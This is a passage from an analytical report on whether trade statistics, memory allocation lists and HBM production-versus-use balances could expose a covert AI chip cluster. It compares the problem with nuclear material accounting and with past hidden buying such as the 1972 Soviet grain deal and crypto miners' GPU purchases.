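Korea's headline export figures are in dollars, so they mix price and quantity. Memory exports in the first half of 2026 were worth about 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *상반기 수출 ICT 비중, 첫 50% 돌파…반도체 수요가 견인* (2026), and by June the contract price of an 8-gigabit DRAM chip had risen eightfold. Dividing the rise in export value by the rise in price suggests that Korea's shipments fell by more than half, which is not credible. Most customers paid much less than the price of that chip implies.

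Segye Ilbo's *‘반도체의 힘’… 11월 수출액 1216억弗 역대 최대* (2026) reports that South Korea's trade ministry attributes November's record exports both to high prices and to new factories that increased the supply of HBM. Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) notes that the published figures do not give HBM's value or separate the effects of price, volume and product mix.

Weight avoids part of this problem because a shipment's weight doesn't depend on its price. SemiAnalysis charts the value per kilogram of Korea's memory exports. When ordinary memory was cheap, a rise in that ratio was a reasonable sign of more HBM. In 2026 it would have risen even without any HBM, because ordinary memory had become so expensive. The weight of multi-chip packages sent to Taiwan would be a better measure, though it would still include phone memory.

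HBM can't be traced much further once TSMC has packaged it. Server builders put the finished accelerators into servers, and customs offices record the exports as computers, with no separate entry for the memory. SemiAnalysis also tracks Taiwan's server production, but its figures don't show where the servers will run. Production had grown 44% in units over a year while the average price rose 39%, and the higher price could reflect more accelerators in each server or more expensive parts.

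Ordinary server memory becomes hard to trace in trade statistics even earlier. Korea's largest chip market is China and Hong Kong, whose factories assemble electronics for the whole world. Asia News Network reports that much of what Korea sends to Hong Kong probably goes on to mainland China. If a covert project bought the DDR5 for 1.5 million H100s there over a year, it would spend about $750 million a month, or 3% of Korea's October chip exports to China and Hong Kong.

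Korea's export statistics do not include memory that Korean companies make and sell in China. Temporary waivers from American export controls have let existing chip factories there keep running, according to AMRO (2026), which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia.

### Would an unknown buyer stand out in the order books?

Allocation lists might identify a buyer where trade statistics cannot. The host memory for 1.5 million H100s would fill about six million 64-gigabyte server modules, and that for 100,000 would fill 400,000. If inspectors could read the lists of all three large memory makers, an unfamiliar company that ordered either quantity directly would stand out. The makers would probably also ask what the modules were for.

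A buyer trying to stay hidden would order finished servers, so suppliers' allocation lists would show only the companies that built them. Suppose five server builders each take 5% of the world's DRAM. If they split the order for the largest cluster equally over a year, each one's allocation would rise by about 3%. That rise would be unlikely to stand out, because TrendForce expected server shipments to grow 17% in 2026.

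A hidden buildout could also get memory from module makers, which buy chips in bulk and sell to distributors and equipment companies. PC companies short of memory turned to the same firms in 2026, so an unusual order would have arrived among many urgent ones from ordinary customers.

The hidden buyer could also be a cloud provider that every memory maker already knows. Its name would raise no suspicion, so inspectors would have to compare its allocation with the servers it had declared. If the provider normally took 5% of the world's DRAM, the host memory for 1.5 million undeclared H100s would be about 14% of its yearly allocation. Inspectors could ask about a gap that large, but the provider could say it was stockpiling memory, as American cloud providers did in 2026 because they lacked processors. To check, inspectors would have to count the modules in its warehouse.

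Allocation lists for HBM are shorter because few companies design accelerators. A new customer, such as a state's own chip program, would be easy to spot, but HBM inside Nvidia's accelerators would appear only under Nvidia's name.

The three lists also don't cover the whole market. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by UDN. Subtracting the three Taiwanese makers in the same ranking leaves about $19 billion, a tenth of the total. Most of that presumably went to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a state-backed Chinese manufacturer. A covert Chinese project could buy its server memory from ChangXin, and foreign inspectors would need China's cooperation to see the order.

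Allocation data would therefore expose a buyer that was new to the market and ordered in its own name. To find a buyer that used an intermediary, inspectors would also need sales records from server builders, module makers and chip designers, but confidentiality terms and competition law may prevent those companies from sharing them. Server builders' records would probably be the most useful, because the builder is often the first company in the chain to know the delivery address.

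## Can the high-bandwidth memory produced be matched to the AI chips known to exist?

Outsiders can match most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to known AI chips, but not closely enough to reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s. Estimates for 2025 leave about a tenth of the world's HBM unassigned, enough for nearly three million H100s. Some of that gap is real demand from companies the estimates don't cover, and some is probably error.

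### The method from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian plants to weapons. One of its tools is the material balance, which compares what a plant should hold with what it does hold. The operator declares its stocks, receipts and shipments, and inspectors check a sample of them with their own measurements. The gap is:

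material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In nuclear accounting, the gap between recorded and measured material is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and some material clings to pipes and tanks. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error could produce. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The error could be as large as 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon. A thief could take several weapons' worth without making the gap look unusual.

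The same calculation for memory gives an unexplained residual:

unexplained residual = HBM produced − HBM in known chips − HBM lost in manufacturing − HBM added to stocks

Matching production to known AI chips works better for HBM than for advanced processor wafers, because AI chips use nearly all HBM, while the wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of those wafers in 2024 and 2025, so the wafers left after subtracting known AI chips would have gone almost entirely into ordinary products.

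Comparing HBM production with the memory in known AI chips can reveal only some kinds of hidden buildout. If a state bought HBM and built its own accelerators, production would exceed the memory in known chips. If a front company bought finished accelerators from Nvidia, there would be no gap, because Nvidia's sales would include those chips and their memory. Finding those accelerators requires a second comparison, between the chips sold and the chips held by known owners.

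### Estimating how much HBM the makers produced

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Components dataset describes the closest public equivalent of an HBM balance. The dataset covers each quarter of 2024 and 2025 and measures HBM in dollars because the best public figures for the market's size are in dollars. Micron put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025.

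Epoch AI derives the quarterly figures by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its share of the market. SK hynix said that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Epoch AI applies those percentages to the company's DRAM revenue, then divides by Counterpoint's estimate of its market share. For Micron, it starts from statements such as one that quarterly HBM revenue had passed $1 billion. It accounts for Samsung's output mainly through the market shares.

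The result depends heavily on the assumed market share. If a maker earned $5 billion from HBM and held 60% of the market, the whole market was worth $8.3 billion. If its true share was 55%, the market was worth $9.1 billion, or 9% more. Epoch AI checks that the quarterly figures add up to roughly the annual totals, which it trusts more than any single quarter.

### Estimating how much HBM the chips used

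The other side of the balance starts from the number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold or took delivery of each quarter. Epoch AI takes these numbers from its own chip sales dataset, which is partly inferred from company revenue, and then makes three adjustments.

The first adjustment is for timing. Packaging plants attach HBM to an accelerator about eight weeks before the accelerator ships, so the method assigns two-thirds of a quarter's HBM use to the previous quarter. If Nvidia sold 300,000 chips between April and June, the memory in 200,000 of them counts towards January to March. The true lag varies, and the dataset's range is 8 to 16 weeks.

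The second adjustment adds memory that companies had used or bought but not yet sold in a chip. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, of which $3.8 billion was raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of the raw materials relate to AI processors and that HBM makes up 30 to 70% of that part, which gives $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM. It also adds chips that export controls left unsold, including 600,000 to 700,000 of the H20, a model Nvidia made for China. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing to partners, so their accounts don't show such stocks, and the dataset probably understates their HBM use.

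The last step converts chips into dollars of HBM:

HBM used = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. When a package fails, the HBM already attached to it is lost. Nvidia's B200, an accelerator from the generation after the H100, carries 192 gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte and a 95% yield, producing 100,000 working B200s would use about $303 million of HBM, including $15 million lost in failed packages.

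### The share that nobody has assigned

The table gives the estimated market for each quarter and the share left after subtracting the four designers' use.

| Quarter | HBM market | Unassigned share |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.5bn | about a third |
| Q2 2024 | $3.5bn | about a third |
| Q3 2024 | $4.9bn | about a third |
| Q4 2024 | $7.5bn | 36% |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5bn | 15% |
| Q2 2025 | $7.9bn | – |
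| Q3 2025 | $9.5bn | 8% |
| Q4 2025 | $11.2bn | 3% |

Over all of 2025, the four designers used about $31.5 billion of the $35 billion market, leaving 10%, or $3.5 billion, unassigned, compared with about 34% in 2024. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still ended at the fourth quarter of 2025, so the dataset has no figures for 2026, the year in which memory prices rose most.

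The remainder includes HBM used by all designers outside the four, HBM that partners held in stock, any unused capacity and errors in the other estimates. Epoch AI lists Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and Cambricon among the designers it doesn't track. A remainder of zero would not prove that the four designers had taken all the HBM, because overestimating their use can hide someone else's.

The residual does seem to reflect a real event in one quarter, the fourth of 2024, when about $2.65 billion of HBM had no known user. The United States was about to restrict HBM exports to China, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped some 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The residual dropped to $940 million the next quarter, after the controls took effect.

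Figures for advanced packaging support this explanation. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 98% of TSMC's capacity for joining HBM to AI processors in the same quarter, so almost none of the unassigned memory can have gone into other companies' accelerators there. Buyers must have stored it or packaged it elsewhere.

Those 7 million stacks held as much memory as 1.4 million H100s, so the method can detect a purchase the size of the largest hidden cluster considered earlier. But Chinese companies were buying lawfully, and the press had already reported it. The dataset came out in May 2026, well over a year later. Without the press reports, an analyst would have had little reason to favor stockpiling over the other explanations.

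A Chinese project that used Chinese-made HBM would not appear in the residual, because the supply estimate covers only the established makers. According to Epoch AI, Huawei already combines domestic HBM with foreign stockpiles and smuggled stacks. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company relied on Chinese HBM alone. The omission is therefore fairly small for the next few years.

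### What a 10% error could hide

Epoch AI puts the price of HBM3E at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with a central value of $15. At $15, a 10% error in the 2025 total equals 233 petabytes, enough memory for 1.2 million B200s. Across the full price range, the error is enough for 1.1 million to 1.3 million B200s. Each B200 has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so the error at $15 is equivalent to about 3 million H100s.

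A cluster of 100,000 H100s contains 8 petabytes of HBM, worth $120 million at the same price, or 0.34% of the 2025 market. An analyst would have to cut a 10% error about thirtyfold just to bring it down to the size of the cluster.

The simulations behind the dataset allow a rough estimate of the real error. Epoch AI ran its model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs, and in about 5% of the runs the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the makers sold. If the gap between sales and use follows a bell curve around $3.5 billion, one standard error is about $2.1 billion, or 6% of the market. Even for a cluster of 1.5 million H100s, the HBM would cost $1.8 billion, which is less than one standard error.

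The table shows how much some of the inputs could change the 2025 balance. The effects come from simple arithmetic on the published ranges, with HBM priced at $15 per gigabyte in every row except the first. The row for Trainium2, Amazon's accelerator, assumes 96 gigabytes per chip.

| Input | Range | Effect on the balance | Compared with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per gigabyte | $14–17 | $6.3bn | about 50 times |
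| Trainium2 chips made | 1.4–2.5 million | $1.6bn | 13 times |
| HBM in Nvidia's raw materials | $0.8–2.1bn | $1.3bn | 11 times |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% | $1.3bn | 11 times |

The assumed price matters most because the supply figure is fixed in dollars. At $14 per gigabyte, the four designers' use falls to $29.4 billion and the residual grows to $5.6 billion. At $17, their use rises to $35.7 billion and the residual disappears. These calculations somewhat overstate the sensitivity to price, because not every chip uses HBM3E and an error in one chip's price need not apply to the others.

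The Trainium2 range comes from an actual correction. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip sales data. The first estimate was also careful, and nothing in the HBM totals had exposed the mistake.

TrendForce estimates that Nvidia accounted for 68% of HBM use in 2025, AMD for 10%, Google for 9% and Amazon for 8%. Epoch AI's estimates are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. No designer's share differs by more than three percentage points, which is good agreement for estimates of this kind. But TrendForce's figures leave 5% of the market for everyone else and Epoch's leave 10%, a difference of about $1.75 billion, which is nearly the cost of the HBM for 1.5 million H100s.

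The dataset also gives inconsistent figures for the unassigned share in late 2024: 36% in its methodology and about 38% in its FAQ. Two percentage points of that quarter's market are worth $150 million, more than the HBM in 100,000 H100s.

### When the design of a chip changes

The balance also depends on knowing how much memory each chip carries, which designers change often. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, an H200 has 141, and a B300, the successor to the B200 in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 288. Nvidia's share of the HBM market rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rise to Nvidia's newer chips carrying more memory.

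Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, which makes this harder. Epoch AI estimates the mix by fitting a curve to six pieces of public evidence. On that curve, the H200's share of shipments rises from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. If the estimated H200 share of the roughly 4 million chips sold outside China were wrong by ten percentage points, the memory total would be wrong by about 24 petabytes, three times the HBM in the 100,000-chip cluster.

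In late 2026, chip designers were considering a more drastic change, from twelve-layer to eight-layer stacks. IT之家 relayed reports that Nvidia might do this for Rubin Ultra, a forthcoming accelerator. Each chip would then carry a third less HBM, so the same supply of memory could equip 50% more chips.

If an analyst estimates that Nvidia takes 69% of the world's HBM by assuming twelve layers throughout, but a third of its chips have eight, the estimate is too high by nearly 8% of the market. In the 2025 market, that would be $2.7 billion of HBM, enough for more than 2 million H100s. A hidden buyer could have taken that much without creating a gap between estimated production and use. The opposite mistake, assuming eight layers when many chips still have twelve, would leave a large amount of HBM unaccounted for even if there were no hidden buyer.

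Nvidia would know the true mix, and analysts could probably establish it later by examining chips on the market. During the switch, though, analysts would have to rely on press reports. Inspectors would most want a reliable balance during a memory shortage, which is also what leads designers to economise on memory.

### From chips to their owners

The second balance starts from all the AI chips sold and subtracts those with a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's ownership estimates to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. The paper calls them chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

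*How to Catch a GPU* assigns 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The paper gives no calculation to get from 4.5 million to its bound of about a million on the largest hidden cluster, so the bound is a judgement about how well tracing would work.

Some evidence supports it. The other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimates that the largest of these, CoreWeave, held about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Tesla reported 120,000. If the 3.36 million still includes CoreWeave, subtracting both leaves about 2.4 million. Government-backed projects, companies and research laboratories own many of those.

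A million is still too low for a firm upper bound. The estimate of smuggling to China mentioned earlier runs up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The other owners would hold most of those chips, and one state could in principle bring them together. The stock has also grown quickly since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments of Google's own accelerators reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the total stock nine months earlier. If the stock doubled and investigators could trace the same share of it, the one million would also double.

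Bookkeeping can also produce errors of that size. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data recorded that the model had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as the paper's bound allows for hidden clusters.

Tracing a chip to its owner also means less here than in a nuclear inspection, because the 15.7 million was estimated rather than counted. Nvidia says roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, financial analysts estimate how that share divides among them, and Epoch AI adjusts the result to fit the companies' capital spending. That adjustment raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue for 2025 from about 11% to 13%. If the 3.36 million is about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, as the methodology suggests,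 one percentage point equals about 130,000 H100-equivalents, so a reasonable one-point adjustment reassigns more hardware than a 100,000-chip cluster contains.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the 20.2 million, or about 3 million, though it was looking only for large sites. If Microsoft or a Chinese cloud provider kept chips at an undeclared site, those chips would still count as traced.

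Customs records offer a partial check. According to the same Epoch AI page, import data suggest that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025 according to the ownership estimates, and the median estimate for smuggling adds 3%. The remaining two percentage points would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents of the 2025 stock. Rounding and the later date of the import data could explain most of this gap, so it is weak evidence of hidden chips.

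### What audited counts would change

If makers reported audited counts of the HBM they shipped, in gigabytes, analysts would no longer need to infer supply from revenue, prices and market shares, and the largest error in the table above would disappear. Counts for each customer would also reveal any state chip program that bought HBM directly, which analysts would otherwise have to infer from a residual.

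The errors on the other side would remain. Packaging yield and the HBM in Nvidia's raw materials each leave the balance uncertain by about $0.65 billion either way. If these errors are independent, they combine to about $0.9 billion, or just under 3% of the 2025 market. Makers' counts alone might cut the standard error from 6% to about 3% at best, before any mistakes in the number of chips. An error of 3% is still enough HBM for about eight clusters of 100,000 H100s.

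Getting much lower would require audited counts from chip designers and packaging companies as well. TSMC would have to report how many stacks it received, attached and scrapped, and Nvidia would have to report how many finished accelerators of each type it received. Inspectors would want to see the scrap, because a company could divert good stacks by recording them as failures.

With all of these records, HBM would be easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant. Plutonium in solution has to be measured, with some error each time, while HBM comes in sealed stacks that can be counted, much as inspectors check finished fuel rods one by one. The 100,000-chip cluster needs about 500,000 stacks of the kind in an H100. At $15 per gigabyte, the 2025 market was roughly 65 million to 97 million stacks, depending on whether each held 36 or 24 gigabytes. The cluster would use 0.34% of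 that memory, and companies that track stacks individually should be able to keep their errors below that share. At the output expected for the end of 2026, the error would have to be below 0.17%.

Even a perfect match between HBM and accelerator production would not reveal the diversion of finished accelerators, so inspectors would also have to count chips where they are installed. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used in its study of smuggling. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it. They amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, far too few to notice in the world totals.

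## Have market data exposed secret buying before?

Prices did not give the first reliable sign of large, hard-to-see buying in any of four earlier cases: the Soviet Union's grain purchases in 1972, cryptocurrency miners' purchases of graphics cards in 2017 and 2018, China's stockpiling of HBM in 2024, and China's oil reserves. Sales and trade figures sometimes showed something unusual. Outsiders usually needed an insider, a company's own records or a look at the goods to learn who was buying and how much.

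### Soviet grain in 1972

In July and August 1972, six American companies agreed to sell the Soviet Union 428 million bushels of wheat, about 11.7 million tonnes. The quantities below come from *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress.

| Seller | Wheat sold, million bushels |
|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 |
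| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 |
| Cargill | 73.5 |
| Cook Industries | 33.1 |
| Bunge | 22.0 |
| Garnac | 20.2 |

Fialka, a reporter at the Washington Star, put the purchase at a quarter of that year's American wheat crop. A team from the buyer, the Soviet state grain trader Exportkhleb, arrived in Washington at the end of June alongside a Soviet delegation negotiating credit for grain purchases. The team telephoned the trading companies from a hotel suite, then dealt with each one separately. Fialka reports that when Cargill's negotiators brought up wheat, the Soviet team turned the conversation back to corn.

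American officials knew about the meetings and soon learned of some sales. They could not get the details because exporters treated them as confidential, according to *Catching Up on Exports Sales*, an article by the consultancy World Perspectives.

The exporters don't seem to have known the total either. Five of the six let GAO see their records. On 4 July, the day before the first of their sales, the five had together sold 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought. Companies that expected an order for hundreds of millions of bushels would probably have stocked up first.

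The wheat price gave little warning for a month because the US government paid exporters the difference between the American price and a target of about $1.63 a bushel. This subsidy kept the price to foreign buyers nearly unchanged until August.

| Date in 1972 | American price per bushel | Subsidy | Price after subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | $1.68 | $0.05 | $1.63 |
| 31 July | $1.80 | $0.16 | $1.64 |
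| 4 August | $1.95 | $0.31 | $1.64 |
| 24 August | $2.12 | $0.38 | $1.74 |
| 25 September | $2.40 | none | $2.40 |

The American price rose only 7% in July, even though one buyer was taking a quarter of the crop. The exporters had sold wheat they did not yet own, and bought it gradually until late September. The price rose as they bought, and by 25 September it was 42% higher than on 3 July. Other buyers added to the rise by rushing to cover their future needs, much as memory customers did in 2025.

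Because of the subsidy, the secrecy also cost the government money. The Department of Agriculture had budgeted $67 million for wheat export subsidies that fiscal year but paid $316 million.

### The warnings that officials had

The earliest public sign concerned the Soviet harvest. On 26 June, three days before Exportkhleb's first calls, American agricultural staff in Moscow reported that a third of the winter grain had died and that the Soviet Union might buy more wheat later in the year. The unclassified report appears in the CIA's *Washington Star Articles, 'Big Soviet Wheat Deal,' Parts 1 and 2* (1972), an internal memo that calls the newspaper's chronology excellent but corrects its account of the crop warnings. In mid-July, the Department of Agriculture published an estimate that the Soviet harvest would be 10 million tons smaller than in 1971. So officials knew the Soviet Union needed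 grain, but not that it was already buying.

A second warning was in the government's own files. Large grain traders had to report their futures positions to the Commodity Exchange Authority, which regulated the futures markets, and file a weekly statement of their stocks, purchases and sales at fixed prices. Reports from a company that had sold 200 million bushels it did not own should have shown a very large sales commitment. But the officials who ran the subsidy program did not receive these reports, and one of the most senior learned that they existed only about a year later.

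GAO concluded that the reports would have alerted the department sooner if officials had enforced the rules and compared the figures. The department's officials were less convinced, because the forms did not separate exports from domestic business and a weekly report could arrive too late when a buyer moved this fast. Both objections seem fair, but even a late and imprecise report would have helped if it had come before the subsidy bill grew nearly fivefold.

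The public learned of the purchases in August. According to Fialka, the news came out through a trade publication that had received a series of telephone calls from a "John Smith", who claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit. When Fialka wrote, nobody had established who he was.

### Compulsory export reports

By its own later account, GAO recommended in July 1973 that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) learn of large impending sales to countries such as the Soviet Union. Congress passed a reporting law the following month, and USDA still runs the reporting program.

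Exporters must report the quantity, type and destination of their sales of the listed commodities every week. They must also report by 3 p.m. the next business day if they sell one destination 100,000 tonnes or more of one commodity in a single day, or more than 200,000 tonnes in a week. The department publishes these large sales the following morning. About 370 exporters take part, and the department publishes only combined figures.

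Under these rules the 1972 purchase would have been hard to miss. The 11.7 million tonnes bought over nine weeks averaged about 1.3 million tonnes a week, more than six times the weekly threshold. Splitting the order into small lots would have done little to hide it, because the weekly report adds up sales of every size.

The Soviet Union still surprised Washington in 1975 with large, unannounced purchases of wheat and corn, according to GAO's *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements*. The two governments then agreed that Moscow would report purchases of American grain above 8 million tonnes a year.

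Two years later Soviet buyers found a way around that agreement. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* describes how, from mid-July 1977, they bought through the European subsidiaries of American grain companies and through European companies with American offices. The agreement did not require them to report such purchases. American agriculture experts and the CIA had forecast, partly from satellite images, a Soviet harvest of 215 million tonnes. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then announced that it would be 194 million. By then Soviet buyers had signed contracts for 18 to 20 million tonnes from the United States, Canada, Australia and India.

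Outside analysts had overestimated the harvest by 11%, and that error concealed most of the extra demand.

GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) concluded that the export reporting system had not worked as an early warning and had failed to provide timely, accurate and complete data. A later GAO review suggested sorting exporters by type, but companies disagreed about what counted as a foreign affiliate.

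In 1980 the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and tried to stop shipments through other countries. GAO's *Monitoring Difficult Shortfall Substantially Offset* found that officials could not monitor these shipments closely, partly because grain is interchangeable and could be rerouted through many ports. Server memory modules are easier to track in principle because makers can give each one a serial number, but the makers' records usually don't show where modules go after they reach the server builder.

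### Cryptocurrency miners and Nvidia's graphics cards

In 2017 cryptocurrency miners started buying GeForce graphics cards, which Nvidia designed for video games. Miners earn coins by running calculations that verify transactions, and graphics cards suit some of those calculations. Ether, the coin most relevant to the mining boom, rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during the year.

The miners did not need to hide their purchases, because they bought the same cards as gamers, often through the same distributors, and nothing in an order showed what the card was for. Nvidia tried to separate the two groups by launching cards specifically for mining, which it counted in a different revenue category. That gave it an exact sales figure for the mining cards, but miners kept buying GeForce cards too.

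An unusual rise in Nvidia's sales soon became visible. Revenue for its second fiscal quarter, which ended in July 2017, was about $250 million above the company's forecast, and on the 10 August earnings call a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether cryptocurrency explained the whole excess. Chief executive Jensen Huang put sales of the mining cards at about $150 million and said they met the large majority of miners' demand, though some small miners also bought GeForce cards. His reply appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), from investors' lawsuit against the company.

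The US Securities and Exchange Commission later examined the same two quarters in *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). It found that Nvidia had information showing that mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming revenue, which rose 52% from a year earlier in the first quarter and 25% in the second. Sales staff, especially in China, had reported this. Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners, so employees estimated the effect using various assumptions. Nvidia first disclosed the effect in its annual report of February 2018. It paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

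RBC analyst Mitch Steves estimated that cryptocurrency had brought Nvidia $1.95 billion in revenue, compared with the $602 million the company had reported, according to Business Insider's *Nvidia's crypto problem may be bigger than it admits* (2019). The Block's *Nvidia may have under reported cryptobusiness revenue by $1 billion* explains that he started from the hash rate, the number of calculations that all the miners on a network carry out each second. An analyst can divide the hash rate by the speed of one card to get the number of cards, then multiply by the price to get the revenue.

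The estimate also depends on an assumption about Nvidia's share of the cards. Steves put total spending at about $2.75 billion and Nvidia's share at around three-quarters. If that share were ten percentage points lower, the estimate for Nvidia would fall by $275 million, almost half of what the company had reported. The Block noted that nobody could confirm the calculation.

Investors suing Nvidia relied partly on another outside estimate, by the consultancy Prysm Group, according to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023). Two of the three judges found the estimate reliable enough when combined with the investors' other allegations, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), a securities law site. Prysm's results were similar to RBC's, and the complaint also cited former Nvidia employees. But the only internal study the complaint described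 in detail supported Nvidia's claim that most miners bought the mining cards.

The miners' role became much clearer when they stopped buying. By the investors' account, Nvidia acknowledged in August 2018 that many miners had bought gaming cards, as its stock of unsold GeForce products grew. In November it cut its forecast, blaming a sharp fall in mining demand. Its shares lost 28.5% in two trading sessions. A hidden AI cluster probably wouldn't produce a similar drop in demand, because its owner would want to keep the hardware running.

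How much miners bought is still in dispute. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene in December 2024, according to FinanceFeeds' *Judge Certifies Nvidia Investor Class in Crypto Mining Revenue Lawsuit*, and in March 2026 the district court let the investors sue as a group but did not decide the amount.

Analysts had better data in this case than they would have for a hidden AI cluster, because the public can track a mining network's total computing power but not an AI cluster's. Even so, the outside estimate for mining was more than three times the company's own and was still in dispute years later.

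### China's HBM stockpile

Chinese companies bought as much HBM as they could in the months before the United States restricted its export in December 2024. Earlier controls had focused on processors and left Chinese firms able to buy huge volumes of HBM, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The buyers did not have to declare their stocks, so outsiders had to estimate how much they held.

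The first reports came from insiders. In August 2024 the Taipei Times (2024) cited unnamed sources who said buyers ranged from satellite manufacturers to the internet company Tencent, but the volume was hard to estimate. Asia Times repeated a Reuters report, also based on unnamed sources, that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Samsung did not publish its own figure.

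Later articles estimated the size of the stockpile. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* also gives the figure of 7 million Samsung stacks mentioned earlier, and dates the purchases to the month before the controls took effect. Wccftech's *China's AI Accelerator Industry Is Nothing Without Access to Foreign HBM* says Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China. If both figures are right and count the same thing, about 60% of the memory arrived in that last month.

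The larger figure, 11.4 million stacks, is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same Wccftech article, that Huawei could have made 805,000 Ascend 910C accelerators but lacked the HBM. Each 910C carries eight stacks, so 805,000 would need about 6.4 million. Even if three in ten packages failed, Huawei would need only about 9.2 million. The shortage makes sense only if much of the memory went to other companies or into earlier products, or if one of the figures is wrong.

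Epoch AI's balance of HBM production and use came out long after these reports, so it could only support a story that was already public.

Taking products apart gave a different kind of evidence. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights dismantled a Huawei accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC told American officials and stopped shipping to the Chinese customer whose design matched the die. In 2025 TechInsights found memory from Samsung and SK hynix in samples of Huawei's 910C accelerator. A teardown can prove which company made a part, but a few samples can't show how many parts the buyer has.

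| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM | Unnamed sources, August 2024 |
| China took about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue | Unnamed sources, August 2024 |
| Huawei used a TSMC die | Teardown, then TSMC's own records |
| $2.65 billion of HBM had no known user in late 2024 | Market data, published in 2026 |
| 7 million or 11.4 million stacks shipped | Analysts' estimates |

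Chinese production has since become the harder part to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's accelerators, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. HBM is therefore the tighter limit on how many accelerators Huawei can finish.

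In the same article, AI Frontiers forecasts that China will make about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for around 600,000 chips comparable to an H100. This chip estimate works only if the 7 million are complete stacks. At eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield, they would be enough for about 610,000 chips. If they were single dies, the number of chips would be several times smaller.

That forecast also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce around 1% of Nvidia's output. If 600,000 H100-equivalents were that 1%, Nvidia would have to sell 60 million in a year, about three times the world's stock at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers describes its figures as highly uncertain. The gap between these forecasts is larger than the biggest undeclared cluster would be, at 100,000 chips. Foreign trade data would not narrow the gap, because they exclude memory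 made and used in China.

### China's oil reserves

China does not publish a regular count of the crude oil in its state reserve and commercial tanks. It does publish monthly figures for crude imports, domestic output and the amount that refineries process. Analysts use them to run a continuous material balance:

change in stocks = imports + domestic output − refinery use − exports

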